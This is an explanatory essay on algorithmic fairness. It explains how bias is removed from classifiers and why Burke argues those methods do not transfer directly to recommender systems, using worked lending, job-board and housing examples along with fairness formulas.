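# Fairness in Recommendation and Fairness in Classification: Why Removing Bias Against a Protected Class Does Not Carry Over Directly

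## How classifiers are made fair, and how recommenders work

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated systems treat individuals and groups justly. Most of its methods were developed for classifiers, which are programs that sort people into categories, such as loan applicants a bank will accept and those it will reject. The standard way to make a classifier fair is called bias removal. Engineers start with a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as sex, race or age that is legally or morally suspect as a basis for unequal treatment. They then change the data, the model or its outputs until the decisions no longer depend on that attribute in some specified way.

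Recommender systems, unlike classifiers, pick out films, songs, news stories or job adverts for one particular person from a catalogue too large to browse. They can also treat people unfairly, but in 2017 the computer scientist Robin Burke argued that methods for making classifiers fair do not carry over simply, because recommenders personalise, broker transactions and affect several parties at once. His argument depends on how each kind of system works, and classifiers are easier to explain first.

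### Classifiers and two kinds of discrimination

A classifier takes facts about a person, such as income, postcode and job history, and outputs a decision Ŷ, which is 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse". Its developers fit it to past records, each with a known outcome Y, such as whether the borrower repaid. A denotes the protected attribute.

Suppose a bank receives 100 applications from a blue group and 100 from a green group, and its classifier approves 50 blue applicants and 30 green ones. One could make two quite different complaints about this.

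One complaint is disparate treatment, which means the bank looked at who was green and marked those people down. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call the plainest version "blatant explicit discrimination", an outright test for group membership followed by a worse outcome. The other complaint is disparate impact, where a rule that never mentions the group still harms its members more. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022) explain in *Fairness in Information Access Systems* that US law lets someone challenge a practice on this ground without showing intent to discriminate. Showing unequal outcomes is not enough to win the case, because it only starts a process with several stages, in which the burden of proof moves between the parties.

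Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for hiring in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate below 80 per cent of the rate for the most-selected group generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The green rate divided by the blue rate is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6, which is well below 0.8. With 50 blue approvals, the bank would need 40 green ones to meet the threshold.

The four-fifths rule is an employment rule that fairness researchers borrowed as a general yardstick. In lending, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed the "effects test" from its equal credit regulation, effective 21 July 2026, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The test barred neutral-looking credit practices that did disproportionate harm. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement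 Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the statute. Most bias-removal methods target the statistical idea of disproportionate harm, which does not depend on how the legal question is settled.

### Two definitions of a fair decision

Statistical parity (also called demographic parity) is the condition that every group receives the favourable decision at the same rate:

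$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{blue}) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{green})$$

The bank misses it by 20 percentage points. It could satisfy it by approving 40 from each group.

Y does not appear in the formula, so parity does not depend on the recorded outcomes, which is attractive if one distrusts the records. But parity also does not constrain who within each group gets the loans. Dwork and colleagues describe a firm that satisfies parity by picking unqualified members of the disfavoured group, then uses their poor results to justify discriminating later. A careless firm could do the same damage by choosing at random. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, also object that if repayment rates really differ between the groups, parity forbids even a perfect predictor, one that approves exactly the people who will repay.

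Their alternative is equal opportunity, the condition that people who merit the favourable decision receive it at the same rate in every group:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=\text{blue}) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=\text{green})$$

Suppose 60 of the blue applicants and 35 of the green applicants would repay. The bank approves 50 blue applicants, of whom 48 would repay, and 30 green applicants, of whom 28 would repay. It therefore approves 80 per cent of the applicants who would repay in each group (48 of 60 and 28 of 35). These decisions satisfy equal opportunity exactly, even though they fail statistical parity and the four-fifths rule.

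The result depends on the figure of 35, which is partly an estimate. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate those outcomes from records shaped by its own past decisions. If the estimates are wrong about 15 refused green applicants who would have repaid, the true rate for that group is 28 of 50, or 56 per cent, which is far from equal opportunity. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, call this problem "negative legacy". A bank that used to turn minority applicants away unassessed has few records of them, and one that rejected good applicants has incorrect labels. Both faults are hard to detect from the training data alone.

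Hardt and colleagues ask for domain-specific scrutiny of the outcome variable, and they present their criterion as a way to find possible problems, not as proof of fairness. They also prove a limit on all tests that use only the joint statistics of score, outcome and group. They construct two imaginary lending markets in which these statistics are identical. In one, the most accurate score uses group membership itself, or a stand-in such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the other, the most accurate score uses only income, which drives repayment there. Any such test must therefore produce the same result for both scores, although most people would judge them very differently.

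### Why leaving the attribute out fails

The obvious remedy, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, is deleting the protected attribute from the model's inputs and changing nothing else. This prevents the crudest kind of disparate treatment, because the model cannot use the attribute directly.

But other columns carry the same information. In an example from Kamishima and colleagues, people of one race live mostly in one district, so a model that uses addresses can give them lower scores without data on race. A model that uses job histories can do the same to women without data on sex, if women more often have gaps from raising children. These columns are called proxies, or "redundant encodings". The effect is often called redlining, after the practice of drawing lines on maps around minority neighbourhoods.

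Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, measured how much deletion achieves. They trained decision trees on four datasets, with and without the protected attribute, and compared the gap between the groups' rates of favourable predictions:

| Dataset | Gap with the attribute (points) | Gap without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch census, 2001 (prestigious job) | 34.9 | 17.9 |
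| German credit records | 11.1 | 9.3 |
| US communities (violent crime) | 40.1 | 38.1 |
| US census (high income) | 16.5 | 16.7 |

Deleting the attribute halved the gap in the Dutch data, to almost 18 points. It made no improvement in the US census data, where the task was to predict high income and the attribute was sex.

An engineer cannot always remove a proxy by finding and deleting a single column. Dwork and colleagues warned in 2011 that when a firm personalises using months or years of online activity, group membership may be "embedded holographically in the history", spread over thousands of small traces. Their example is sexual orientation on Facebook. An informal study had predicted it for men from the declared preferences of their male friends, so deleting the profile field would hide very little.

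### Removing bias before, during and after training

Because deleting the protected attribute is not enough, bias removal has to act on the link between the attribute and the decision. It can do this in three places, each illustrated below with the bank's numbers.

**Before training**, the bank can repair its data, which here are the 200 past decisions it will use to train its next model. Kamiran and Calders do this by changing some of the labels, a method they call massaging. The number of changes needed in each group is the gap in approval rates multiplied by the two group sizes and divided by the total, which gives 0.2 × 100 × 100 / 200 = 10. Ten green refusals become approvals and ten blue approvals become refusals, leaving 40 approvals in each group. To choose which labels to change, the method ranks everyone with a preliminary model and picks the borderline cases. In their hiring example,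 with five men and five women, one change in each group is enough. The rejected woman with the highest score (40 per cent) is relabelled as accepted, and the accepted man with the lowest score (69 per cent) is relabelled as rejected.

Changing the labels like this is rather intrusive. Their second method, reweighing, leaves the labels unchanged and gives each record a weight. The weight is the frequency expected for that combination of group and decision if the two were independent, divided by the observed frequency. Half of the bank's applicants are green and 40 per cent of all applicants got a loan, so green approvals should make up 20 per cent of the records if group and decision were independent. They make up only 15 per cent, so each gets a weight of 1.33. Blue approvals get 0.8, green refusals about 0.86 and blue refusals 1.2. In the weighted data, both groups have an approval rate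 of 40 per cent.

Neither method guarantees that the new model will be fair, because the model only learns from the repaired data. In Kamiran and Calders's 2011 experiments, it was mostly fairer. On the US census data, a nearest-neighbour classifier (one that copies the labels of the most similar past cases) had a gap of 17.93 points. A sampling version of reweighing, which duplicates or drops borderline records, cut this to 0.11 with a modest loss of accuracy. Some loss is almost unavoidable. Kamiran and Calders show that, with two groups of equal size and a fixed number of approvals, even a perfect classifier loses half a point of accuracy for every point of gap it closes. In the bank example, flipping 20 of the 200 labels narrows the gap by 20 points and lowers accuracy by 10. But accuracy here means agreement with the old labels, and if a biased process produced those labels, it is debatable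 how much the loss matters, as Kamiran and Calders acknowledge.

**During training**, one can build the fairness condition into what the model learns. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, do this by putting an intermediate description between the raw data and the decision. Training pulls this description in two directions: to keep as much as possible about each applicant, and to hide which group the applicant comes from. Course slides from the University of Toronto write the hiding condition as

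$$\Pr(Z=k \mid A=1) = \Pr(Z=k \mid A=0)$$

where Z is the code that stands in for the applicant. If 12 per cent of blue applicants receive code 7, so must 12 per cent of green ones. A bank that decides from the codes alone then satisfies statistical parity whatever rule it applies to them, so the same codes can be reused for other decisions.

The prejudice remover of Kamishima and colleagues is more direct. Ordinary training looks for the settings that best fit the records. Their version minimises

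$$-\text{fit} + \eta R + \text{a standard term against overfitting}$$

where R is a penalty that grows with the mutual information between decision and attribute, meaning how much one learns about a person's group from the decision alone:

$$\sum_{y,a} \Pr(y,a)\,\ln\frac{\Pr(y,a)}{\Pr(y)\Pr(a)}$$

This comes to about 0.021 for the bank's 50 and 30 approvals, and zero for 40 and 40. η sets the weight of the penalty.

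A 2012 test of this method used census income data, with sex as the protected attribute. A standard model without the sex column was right 85.0 per cent of the time and had a gap of 18 points between men and women. With η at 5, accuracy was 84.2 per cent and the gap was 14 points. With η at 15, accuracy was 80.1 per cent and the gap was 5 points. With η at 30, the gap was only 1 point, but accuracy had fallen to 76.9 per cent. Only about 24 per cent of the people in these data have high incomes, so labelling everyone "low" would be right roughly 76 per cent of the time. This suggests that the gap at η = 30 is small largely because the model has stopped distinguishing between people.

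**After training**, the bank can leave the model as it is and adjust how it uses the scores, as Hardt and colleagues do. Most lending models produce a score, and the bank approves everyone above a cut-off. The bank can instead set a separate cut-off for each group, raising one and lowering the other until the chosen condition holds, whether parity or equal opportunity. This adjustment needs only the score, the group and summary statistics about outcomes.

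"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" compares cut-offs using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute and a hypothetical lender that profits when at least 82 per cent of a group of borrowers do not default. A single cut-off for everybody earned 99.3 per cent of the maximum profit, but among people who would not have defaulted, black people were much less likely to get a loan than white or Asian people. Cut-offs set for equal opportunity earned 92.8 per cent of the maximum, and those set for statistical parity earned 69.8 per cent. Another argument for equal opportunity concerns incentives. When the score predicts badly for a small group, a single cut-off harms that group through refused loans, whereas equal opportunity shifts the loss to the lender, who can pay for better data.

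However, the bank must look at each applicant's group when it decides and require different scores from different groups. This is hard to distinguish from disparate treatment, even if the aim is to correct disparate impact. To avoid this, Kamiran and Calders designed their methods to use the protected attribute in training but not in the final decision, partly because a firm may have to justify in court how it makes decisions.

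### How a recommender works

A recommender starts with a catalogue of items and a user who wants something. Ekstrand and colleagues call what the user wants an "information need". The system cannot observe this need directly, so it has to infer it from a typed query, or from what the user has rated, clicked, streamed or bought before.

The classic technique is collaborative filtering, which recommends items to a user from the behaviour of many users. Imagine a job board where people rate adverts from 1 to 5 according to how well the job would suit them. Some cells are empty, because nobody rates everything:

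| | Ward nurse | Care assistant | School cook | Warehouse picker | Forklift driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | – | 1 |
| User 2 | 4 | – | – | – | 1 |
| User 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | – |
| User 4 | – | 2 | – | 4 | 4 |

The task is to predict the ratings missing from the table. User 2 has rated only two adverts, but both ratings are similar to User 1's, and User 1 liked the care assistant job, so a system could recommend that job to User 2. Early systems worked in much this way, by finding a user's nearest neighbours in the table.

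A more compact approach gives every user and every advert a short list of numbers. The user's list is the user embedding, the system's representation of that person's tastes. The predicted rating is the dot product of the two lists: multiply them position by position and add up the results. Training begins with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them until the predictions come close to the ratings that people actually gave. In symbols, it minimises

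$$\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{rated}} (r_{ui} - p_u \cdot q_i)^2$$

where r is the rating, p the user's embedding and q the advert's, usually with a small extra term to keep the numbers from growing too large.

Embeddings of two numbers each are enough for this table. Suppose User 2's embedding is (2.0, 0.5), and the adverts' embeddings are (1.8, 0.4) for care assistant, (1.0, 1.0) for school cook and (0.4, 1.6) for warehouse picker. User 2's predicted rating for care assistant is 2.0 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 3.8. For school cook it is 2.5, and for warehouse picker it is 1.6. The system outputs a list of the unrated adverts ranked by predicted rating, with care assistant at the top. This ranking matters to the employers behind the adverts as well as to the person reading it.

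From the result, one might interpret the first number as a taste for care work and the second as a taste for warehouse work, but these meanings were not given to the algorithm. Commercial systems use far longer embeddings, rely more on clicks and purchases than on ratings, and often replace the dot product with a neural network. They also retrain on how users respond to the lists they receive. Ekstrand and colleagues note that such data tends to reflect the system's earlier choices, which is to be expected, since users can't click on adverts they were never shown.

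The table has no column for sex, race or age. Collaborative filtering does not need one, and its input usually lacks demographic data. Such a recommender therefore uses fairness through unawareness by default, but it works on a long record of online behaviour, which is the kind of data Dwork and colleagues warned about. If most of the people drawn to nursing adverts are women, the first number in the embedding will correlate fairly closely with sex, even though the table does not record it.

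The missing group labels also make bias harder to correct. Reweighing requires the group behind each past record. The prejudice remover and the hidden-group codes require it during training, and separate cut-offs require it at every decision. A job board that wanted to use any of these methods would first have to ask users for their group or guess it. Ekstrand and colleagues advise against guessing gender from names or profile pictures, because the guesses are error-prone and deny people control over their own identities.

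## Which assumptions of fair classification fail in recommendation

Burke (2017) argues in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* that a job board could not simply reuse the methods built for the bank, even if it filled in the missing group labels by asking its users for their sex and race. He makes the argument in a few pages, with examples but no experiments.

### No shared ranking of items

Everyone who applies to a bank wants Ŷ to be 1. Statistical parity and equal opportunity both depend on this, because they compare how often each group gets the favourable decision. A recommender has no decision that is favourable to everyone, because it is meant to give different users different items. A list headed by the care assistant job suits User 2 in the table above but is little use to User 4, who gave that job a 2.

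Burke gives the example of a job board whose operator wants men and women with similar qualifications to see jobs of similar rank and salary. Burke raises the possibility, without claiming to have measured it, that men click more readily on high-paying jobs, perhaps out of optimism. If so, a system that learns from clicks will put those jobs nearer the top for men, even if its data does not include users' sex and it records every click correctly.

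Suppose a man and a woman are accountants with the same experience. Half the job adverts each of them sees pay £70,000 and half pay £45,000. He clicks on six in ten of the well-paid ones and four in ten of the others. She clicks on three in ten of the well-paid ones and seven in ten of the others. If the job board then recommends ten jobs to each of them in the same proportions as their clicks, his pay £60,000 on average and hers pay £52,500.

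It is hard to tell from the clicks whether she has lost anything. Burke notes that some people would accept a lower salary for flexible hours, a shorter commute or better benefits, and this user may be one of them. Without a ranking of jobs that all users share, the operator has no grounds for calling her list the worse one. Burke argues that the operator must go beyond personalisation, name salary as the key outcome, and make the algorithm sensitive to the salaries it offers each protected group. Choosing salary is a policy decision, because nothing in the click data justifies putting it above commuting time. Burke describes a tension between the personalised view of recommendation and a "regulatory view that values particular outcomes".

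### Fairness to consumers, to providers and to both

A job recommendation also affects the employer. Recommenders exist to facilitate transactions, so every place on a list is an opportunity for someone other than the reader. In Burke's example, a job board might need to recommend jobs at minority-owned businesses to the most desirable candidates as often as it recommends jobs at white-owned ones. The same lists would then have to be fair to both job seekers and employers.

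Burke calls those who receive recommendations consumers, those who supply or stand behind the items providers, and the operator the platform. This gives three kinds of system, according to whom the platform has to treat fairly:

- **Consumer fairness.** A credit card company recommends its own offers to customers. All the offers come from one bank, so there is no other provider to wrong.
- **Provider fairness.** On Kiva, a charitable lending site, members fund interest-free loans to small entrepreneurs through local field partners. The members are in effect donors who gain nothing directly, so Burke sees no fairness issue on their side. But their known biases could starve some partners of capital.
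- **Two-sided fairness.** A rental site may need to show minority tenants properties similar to those it shows white tenants, and also to refer well-qualified tenants to minority landlords as often as to white ones.

Providers are in a weaker position than consumers in one respect, because they have to wait. A job seeker can come back tomorrow and ask for another list, whereas a small firm depends on a suitable candidate turning up, which may happen rarely. Burke also warns that varied lists don't guarantee fairness to providers. A system could put the same two minority-owned firms on every list and never show any of the others. (His own remedy, a market in which providers bid for places with artificial money, belongs with the experiments on provider fairness.)

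It isn't always obvious who the provider is. Burke meant Kiva's field partners, but Abdollahpouri and Burke (2019), in *Multi-stakeholder Recommendation and its Connection to Multi-sided Fairness*, give that role to the borrowers. The choice matters because, if one partner represents 10,000 borrowers and another represents 100, giving both partners equal attention gives each of the second partner's borrowers a hundred times as much. Kiva had no personalised recommendations when Burke wrote, but *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) describes recommenders as influencing which loans lenders see on platforms like Kiva, and notes that researchers have found "myriad interpretations of fairness" among the people involved.

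Recommendations also affect people who are neither consumers nor providers. Abdollahpouri and Burke add "side stakeholders", such as the couriers on Uber Eats, whose workload and travel depend on which restaurants the app recommends. Ekstrand and colleagues add the people the items are about. If an image search for "CEO" returns mostly white men, it misrepresents women who never used the site or uploaded anything to it.

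### Five assumptions and the formulas that rest on them

Ekstrand and colleagues present the argument as five contrasts between lending and recommendation. Burke is one of the four authors, so the paper develops his position and doesn't independently check it. They build on *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, in which Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) observed that standard evaluations treat decisions as separate, equal in stakes, and made at the same time.

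#### Separate or competing decisions

On paper, a bank can approve another green applicant without refusing a blue one. The separate cut-offs of Hardt and colleagues depend on this, because lowering the green cut-off lets more green applicants through and changes nobody else's result. In symbols, with S for an applicant's score and t for the cut-off of that applicant's group, the rule is

$$\hat{Y}=1 \ \text{ if } \ S \geq t_A$$

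This rule loses its meaning in a list with k places. An item gets in if fewer than k others score higher for that user, so the result for one advert depends on the scores of all the rest. A firm can move up only if another moves down. One item can also reduce the value of another. If a news site leads with one story, an equally good article on the same story may lose second place to something on a different subject, because some systems deliberately vary the top of the list. And if Ŷ can only be 0 or 1, it has the same value for first place and fifth, even though readers treat them differently.

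#### One decision or many

In the parity formula, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = green) is the share of green applicants who were successful, which assumes that each applicant has one result. A job advert might be considered for ten thousand lists in a week and come first on some of them, so it has no single Ŷ. The natural replacement is an average over many lists. Ekstrand and colleagues point out that this gives the platform some flexibility, because an item that misses first place today can have it tomorrow.

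Repeated recommendation also changes the data the system learns from. The essay *Personalization, Fairness and Post-Userism* describes a recruiter whose early clicks favour male candidates, perhaps without the recruiter noticing. The system responds with lists of mostly men, so most of the next clicks go to men, and the system treats those clicks as further evidence of what the recruiter wants. A fairness check on the first day could show perfect parity and miss this feedback. Research has been slow to deal with the problem. A 2026 thesis on measuring fairness from stored data, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, still lists repeated rounds of recommendation as future work.

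#### Decisions that depend on the user

Fair classification assumes that the correct output does not depend on who views it. A borrower's risk score, for example, should be the same whichever loan officer opens the file. This assumption fails in recommendation, where a search for "python" should give different results to a programmer and a herpetologist.

The formula that suffers most here is individual fairness, the main proposal of Dwork and colleagues, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly:

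$$D(M(x), M(y)) \leq d(x, y)$$

Here d(x, y) is how much two people, x and y, differ in ways relevant to the task, M(x) is person x's probabilities of getting each possible outcome, and D is the distance between two people's sets of probabilities. If two loan applicants are equally creditworthy, d is zero and they must have the same chance of a loan, which seems right.

*Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) shows how requiring equally qualified people to have the same chance of each outcome goes wrong when they want different things. In its example, a university assigns interviews at a careers fair to three equally qualified students, who each prefer a different employer. Each employer has one interview to give. Giving each student their favourite would please everyone, but it would break the requirement because their chances of each interview would differ. The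 requirement instead leads to a lottery in which each student has a one-in-three chance of their favourite.

Statistical parity can also hold when recommendations do not match one group's preferences. Dwork and colleagues describe an advertiser who shows a product to members of one group who are likely to want it and to members of another who are very unlikely to. Both groups can see the advert at the same rate, but only the first gets any use from it.

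#### Objective or subjective outcomes

Equal opportunity compares people for whom Y = 1. In lending, Y records whether someone repaid, which is the same no matter who evaluates them. In recommendation, Y usually records whether a particular user liked or clicked on an item, so the same item can have Y = 1 for one user and Y = 0 for another. One can still calculate the formula over user-item pairs, but it no longer compares people who merit something.

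Suppose the recruiter's database has 100 men and 100 equally qualified women, and the recruiter would click on 60 of the men and 20 of the women. A system that shows only those 80 people satisfies equal opportunity, because it shows everyone with Y = 1 (everyone the recruiter would click on), but the recruiter sees three men for every woman. Pessach and Shmueli (2020) make the related point that fairness conditions based on recorded outcomes assume that an unbiased process produced those outcomes. Here the outcome is the recruiter's own preference, so using it as Y treats prejudice against women as a difference in merit.

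#### One affected class or several

Statistical parity, equal opportunity and the separate cut-offs all use a single protected attribute, A. In a loan decision, A describes the applicant. On a rental site, it could be the tenant's race or the landlord's, and a fairness condition on one does not constrain the other.

Even separate fairness conditions for tenants and landlords may not be enough to make a rental site fair. Ekstrand and colleagues imagine a site that steers tenants with poor credit histories to minority landlords and tenants with better credit to other landlords. The site could show every group of tenants equally good flats and give every group of landlords the same number of referrals, yet still send all the risky tenants to minority landlords. Neither condition measures how the site pairs tenants with landlords, which is where the unfairness lies.

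Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019) point out in *Beyond Personalization* that once a platform adjusts lists to benefit providers, its scores are no longer predictions of what the user will like. The system may then rank a song above one the user prefers without making an error.

### Is lending really so different?

Several of these contrasts look weaker on closer inspection. Lending also has more than one interested party, as Ekstrand and colleagues acknowledge. The bank wants a profit, the applicant wants a loan, and neighbourhood residents want access to credit without a wave of foreclosures. The difference lies in the research, which has usually treated the applicant as the only party owed fairness. A bank regulator might well take a broader view.

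Loan decisions can also affect one another. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a family in which refusing one member a loan makes it harder for another to repay theirs. A bank with a fixed sum to lend has to choose between applicants, as does an employer with one vacancy or a university with 200 places. People also apply for credit more than once. Competition, repetition and the number of parties therefore seem to be differences of degree between classification and recommendation.

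In recommendation, one user may be glad to see an item that another would rather not see at all, so the benefit can change sign as well as size. The stakes of a loan also vary, and Mitchell and colleagues note that refusing someone money for their education is likely to do more harm than refusing someone else a similar sum for a holiday home, but both applicants want the loan. Burke's point about preference therefore has no real counterpart in lending, and it accounts for the third and fourth contrasts.

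Another objection is that recommendation is often a form of classification. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) rightly note in *Fairness in Recommendation* that recommendation problems "can usually be formulated as classification or ranking tasks". Whether a user will click on an advert is a yes-or-no question, and if users' sex is recorded, an engineer could calculate every measure in the previous section. The same survey lists what makes the problem harder in practice, including very sparse data. A site with a million users and 10,000 items has ten billion possible user-item pairs, but data on very few of them.

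But a measure can be calculated even when it is unclear what the result means. If the favourable decision is "the system predicts a click on this nursing advert", parity requires the system to predict clicks at equal rates for men and women. Whether anyone benefits from that depends on whether the men predicted to click want nursing jobs, so the engineer still has to consider preferences.

The best counterexample to a strong reading of Burke is the motivating case in Dwork and colleagues' paper, which did much to found fair classification. The case came from a 2010 newspaper report about a tracking network called [x+1], which used people's browsing history, location and shopping behaviour to sort them into 66 groups, with names like "White Picket Fences". The bank Capital One used the groups to decide which credit card to show each visitor. The worry was steering, the illegal practice of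 guiding minority customers towards worse credit. Capital One was choosing one item from a catalogue for each person based on past behaviour, which is recommendation by any ordinary definition.

Burke uses the same case as his example of consumer fairness, and he suggests adapting the codes that Zemel and colleagues used for classification. The system would match each user to one of a set of prototypes, which are typical profiles built from the hidden factors in the rating data. If each prototype were equally common in every group and the bank based its offers only on the prototypes, the offer someone saw would reveal nothing about their group. Burke adds that the designer would have to limit the loss in ranking accuracy, and he leaves the idea for future work.

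The method suits this case because most of the assumptions of fair classification hold. One bank supplies all the offers, so no other provider has a claim. The bank can show its best card to a thousand people as easily as to one. It makes the decision about a first-time visitor once. Most importantly, everyone is better off with a lower interest rate on the same card, though some people also want air miles. The case is therefore compatible with Burke's claim that classification methods do not carry over directly to recommendation.

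### Salaries, interest rates and taste

Recommended items differ in whether users agree on what makes them better. Other things being equal, everyone would choose a higher salary, a lower interest rate on a loan or a lower rent for the same flat, so these could be said to have a common value. Users mostly don't agree in this way about songs and films.

Where there is a common value, something very like the classification formulas can be used again. For job seekers with the same qualifications q, the operator could require

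$$E[\text{salary} \mid A=\text{woman}, q] = E[\text{salary} \mid A=\text{man}, q]$$

where E is the average over the jobs on their lists. The two accountants fail this test by £7,500. The operator can measure the gap, set a limit on it and rearrange the lists to meet that limit, much as a bank adjusts its approvals. The difficulty is in the words "other things being equal". If she really does prefer a short commute, the adjusted list contains better-paid jobs that she is less likely to want.

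Housing is similar, though the reason for fixing the outcome is partly legal. Estate agents in the United States regularly steered minority buyers to a limited set of neighbourhoods, which the Fair Housing Act forbids. Ekstrand and colleagues point out that a property site therefore has to look at which homes it shows each group. It cannot rely on measures of user satisfaction, because people click on what they are shown. A site could predict clicks equally well for everyone while steering some buyers away from whole districts.

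For matters of taste, equal lists are the wrong goal, and Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems*, argue that equal satisfaction is a poor one too. Suppose the best possible list would satisfy one listener 90 per cent of the time and another, with rarer tastes, only 60 per cent. The only way to make them equal is to give the first listener worse music, which does nothing for the second. They propose a different condition, envy-freeness, under which no user would be better off with somebody else's recommendations:

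$$u^m(\pi^n) \leq u^m(\pi^m) + \epsilon \quad \text{for all users } m, n$$

Here π is a user's recommendation policy, uᵐ is how much user m would benefit from that policy, and ε is a small tolerance. The condition allows large differences between groups if they reflect users' preferences, and it does not compare one person's satisfaction with another's. To test it, an auditor sometimes shows a user the recommendations meant for someone else and records the response. The test requires access to the live system, which most outside auditors do not have.

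Envy-freeness works for songs partly because songs aren't scarce. Abdollahpouri and colleagues note that a hit recommended to one person is just as good for the next. But recommending an attractive job to one person may mean more competition for another. When outcomes are scarce, some envy is reasonable. In the careers fair example, Kim and colleagues add a student with much lower marks who also wants the interview at X. That student envies the one who gets it, but hasn't been discriminated against.

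Kim and colleagues therefore keep the classification condition but allow departures from it that people would choose for themselves. Suppose there are 100 blue users and 100 green users, and everyone except 30 of the greens would like to see an advert. Showing it to all the blues and the 70 interested greens breaks ordinary statistical parity by 30 percentage points. The new condition permits this because every green user likes the result at least as much as they would like parity, which would mean showing the advert to all 200 people. Showing it to all the blues and none of the greens would still fail, because the 70 would lose out. The method requires knowing what people want, though, and Kim and colleagues warn that a system may estimate a minority's preferences less accurately than a majority's.

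### When tastes reflect past discrimination

Both of these conditions take people's preferences as given. Measured by clicks, each accountant prefers their own list of ten jobs. She would click on about 5.8 of the jobs on her list and 4.6 of those on his, while he would click on 5.2 of his and 4.6 of hers. The lists therefore satisfy envy-freeness despite the £7,500 gap.

If she clicks that way because she wants to live near her parents, this is a good result. But her clicks may also partly reflect how employers write adverts. *Personalization, Fairness and Post-Userism* cites research from 2014 which found that women are less likely to click on job adverts with masculine wording, such as "rock star programmer", and notes that this is not evidence of their ability to do the job. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish statistical bias, where data misrepresent the world, from societal bias, where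 data correctly record an unjust world. Better data collection can reduce statistical bias, but the accountant's clicks could be free of it and still lead to recommendations for jobs that underpay her.

*Beyond Parity* (2017), a study of fairness in collaborative filtering, found that unfairness can arise even when ratings accurately reflect what users like. Its measures assume that users rate items according to their true preferences. Correcting ratings that don't reflect those preferences may, according to the paper, require extra information or outside intervention. A job board, for example, could ask people directly about pay, hours and commuting, or test reworded adverts. It could also set a target for salaries, as Burke suggests, and accept that some users will see jobs they would not have clicked on. Kim and colleagues accept that in some legal settings fairness may require going against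 individual preferences.

The case for overriding a preference is stronger when it affects somebody else's chances. Unlike the accountant's clicks, which shape her own list, the recruiter's clicks decide whether women get interviews, and a preference for male candidates doesn't deserve to be served the way a preference for jazz does. *Personalization, Fairness and Post-Userism* suggests that every list a recruiter sees should include at least some candidates from each protected group, and that recruiters should know about the rule. For music, it considers a looser rule acceptable, under which artists from different groups get fair attention across the whole service but individual listeners can keep their narrow tastes.

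Past discrimination can also make the same behaviour mean different things in different groups, so removing group information may do harm. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority culture that steers its most talented students into engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while the majority does the reverse. An organisation that looks for talent among people with a background in finance will pick the wrong members of the minority, even if it selects both groups at the same rate. A recommender that interpreted everyone's clicks on finance jobs in the same way would make the same mistake, and could correct it only by using each person's group membership.

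## What can be proved about parity, ranking and combined systems

If men and women want different jobs, a job board that recommends every job to both groups at the same rate must serve some of them badly. The minimum number of mistakes is easy to calculate, and it is one of several facts about fair recommendation that researchers have proved. A proof holds for every algorithm that meets its assumptions, so the open question is usually how far real recommenders meet them.

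### The cost of equal recommendation rates

Suppose 60 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men on a job board want nursing jobs. The board decides whether to recommend a nursing advert to each user, and statistical parity requires it to recommend the advert to n women and n men. The board makes an error when it leaves out someone who wants a nursing job or includes someone who doesn't.

If n is below 60, at least 60 − n women miss an advert they want. If n is above 20, at least n − 20 men get one they don't want. In general,

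$$\text{mistakes} \;\geq\; |60 - n| + |n - 20| \;\geq\; 40$$

If the board picks the right people, the total is exactly 40 mistakes for any n from 20 to 60. Outside that range it is higher. At n = 20, 40 women miss out. At n = 60, 40 men get an unwanted advert. At n = 40, 20 women miss out and 20 men get an unwanted advert. Under parity, the operator can choose how the mistakes are divided between women and men, but cannot reduce the total below 40, a fifth of all users.

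*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves the general version for classifiers, which applies unchanged to this yes-or-no recommendation. Under statistical parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their shares with Y = 1, which here is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Each percentage point of difference allowed between the groups' recommendation rates lowers this minimum by one point. If the board may recommend the advert to women at a rate 10 points higher than to men, it can make as few as 30 mistakes, and with a gap of 40 points it can make none.

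The theorem adds the groups' error rates without weighting them by population, which matters when the groups differ in size. Suppose there are 900 women and 100 men, with the same preferences as before. The common rate that produces the fewest mistakes is now 60 per cent. At that rate, the board makes no mistakes about women and 40 about men. The overall error rate is only 4 per cent, so an engineer who looked only at that number would think parity barely reduced accuracy.

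The bound gives a missed job and an unwanted advert equal weight, but someone who misses a job they wanted has probably lost more than someone who scrolls past an advert. If so, n = 60 is a sensible choice, at least on a page with room to spare. In a list of five, the unwanted advert pushes something else out. The bound also takes preferences as given, even where they reflect past discrimination. The looser parity condition of Kim and colleagues avoids both kinds of mistake, because it lets the board recommend the advert to just the 60 women and 20 men who want it.

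### What erasing an attribute guarantees

Attribute erasure can also produce parity, without the operator setting a rate for each job. It means training or transforming user embeddings so that nobody can predict a protected attribute from them. Its guarantee comes from the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, which implies that processing cannot extract information that the data do not contain.

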